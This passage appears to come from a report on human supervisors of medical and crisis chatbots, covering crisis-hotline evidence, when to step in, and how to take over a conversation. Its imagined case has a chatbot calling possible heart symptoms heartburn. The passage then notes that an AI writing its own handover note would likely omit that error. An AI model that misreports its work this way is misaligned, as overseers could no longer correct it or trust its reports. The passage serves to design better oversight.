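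Talking can also be enough to handle an emergency. The Canadian overdose hotline studied in *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events* had 28 mental health emergencies in a little over two years, and staff handled 18 of them by talking alone. One caller was having a panic attack after using crack and thought he was overdosing, but he adamantly refused an ambulance. The operator noted his name, address and medications, then talked to him until he felt safe.

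Getting the address first was sensible because the operator could then still send help if the caller got worse. A chatbot's supervisor could similarly have the AI ask where the user is and whether anyone is with them. But 28 cases without a comparison group don't show that talking was the best choice in each, and callers to an overdose hotline may have been unusually willing to talk.

A supervisor may also be wrong about the conversation. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses worsened more of them than they improved, so a confident correction can introduce an error. When there is time, she has good reason to ask a question before contradicting the AI.

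These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Most of the evidence for restraint concerns police, involuntary hospital care and frequent interruptions, while the case for acting early is strongest for small measures such as a question or a correction. A supervisor can prompt the AI at the first sign of trouble and still be slow to call the police. The arguments do conflict when someone is in immediate danger and refuses help, and researchers studying crisis calls have not established how often an involuntary rescue does more good than harm.

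Offering a follow-up would also give supervisors an option between doing nothing and taking over. In Gould and colleagues' study, 28.9% of callers at imminent risk agreed to a follow-up from the centre. A chatbot service could likewise offer to have someone write to the user the next morning.

### Taking over mid-conversation

A supervisor who takes over a conversation needs to know who the user is, what they want, where they are, what the AI has told them and whether they have acted on it. In a medical conversation, the most urgent fact may be that the user swallowed a tablet ten minutes ago because the chatbot recommended it, even though a doctor taking over from a colleague would usually ask about symptoms first.

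The questions nobody has asked yet are just as important. Gould and colleagues found that on nearly 40% of imminent-risk calls, workers did not know whether the caller had attempted suicide before. When an attempt was in progress, they were also more likely not to know basic facts such as whether the caller was intoxicated, perhaps because they had stopped asking questions and started arranging help. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency should expect some basic facts to be missing, even if the transcript is long.

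Someone who has read along from the start will know most of this. Anyone else needs a short handover note, such as this one for an imaginary patient:

> A 58-year-old man is alone at home in Leeds. He has had chest tightness since nine and now feels it in his jaw. The chatbot told him it was probably heartburn. He took an antacid and was about to go to bed. Nobody has asked about his heart or told him to call an ambulance.

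The note takes about 12 seconds to read. But if the AI writes it, it is most likely to leave out the third and last sentences, because an AI that treated heartburn as a reasonable answer would not report it as an error. A separate model could write the note, or the supervisor could read the AI's last few replies before relying on the note.

The supervisor's first message should tell the user that a person is now writing and explicitly withdraw any dangerous advice. "I'm a doctor and I've been reading this chat. Please don't go to bed yet, because this could be your heart" does both. If she only adds better advice below the AI's, the patient has to choose between them and may prefer the answer that lets him sleep. She should also not make him repeat what he has already typed unless she needs to check it.

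If she then passes him to someone else, she should stay until that person has answered. Staff on the Canadian overdose line stay on the phone until help arrives. The 988 Lifeline policy requires a centre that sends emergency services to confirm that they reached the person, and to record what it did if it could not. If a chatbot displays a crisis number and closes the window, nobody at the service would know whether the user called.

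The live trials offer little evidence on how well such handovers work. The Boston physicians never ended a chat with AMIE, and Alan's doctors hid only three of Mo's messages. Rehearsals with actors, like those suggested for therapy supervisors, could also test handovers by having the supervisor take over, sometimes after reading along and sometimes with only a summary. Researchers could time how long she takes to send a useful message, then ask the actor which advice the patient would have followed.
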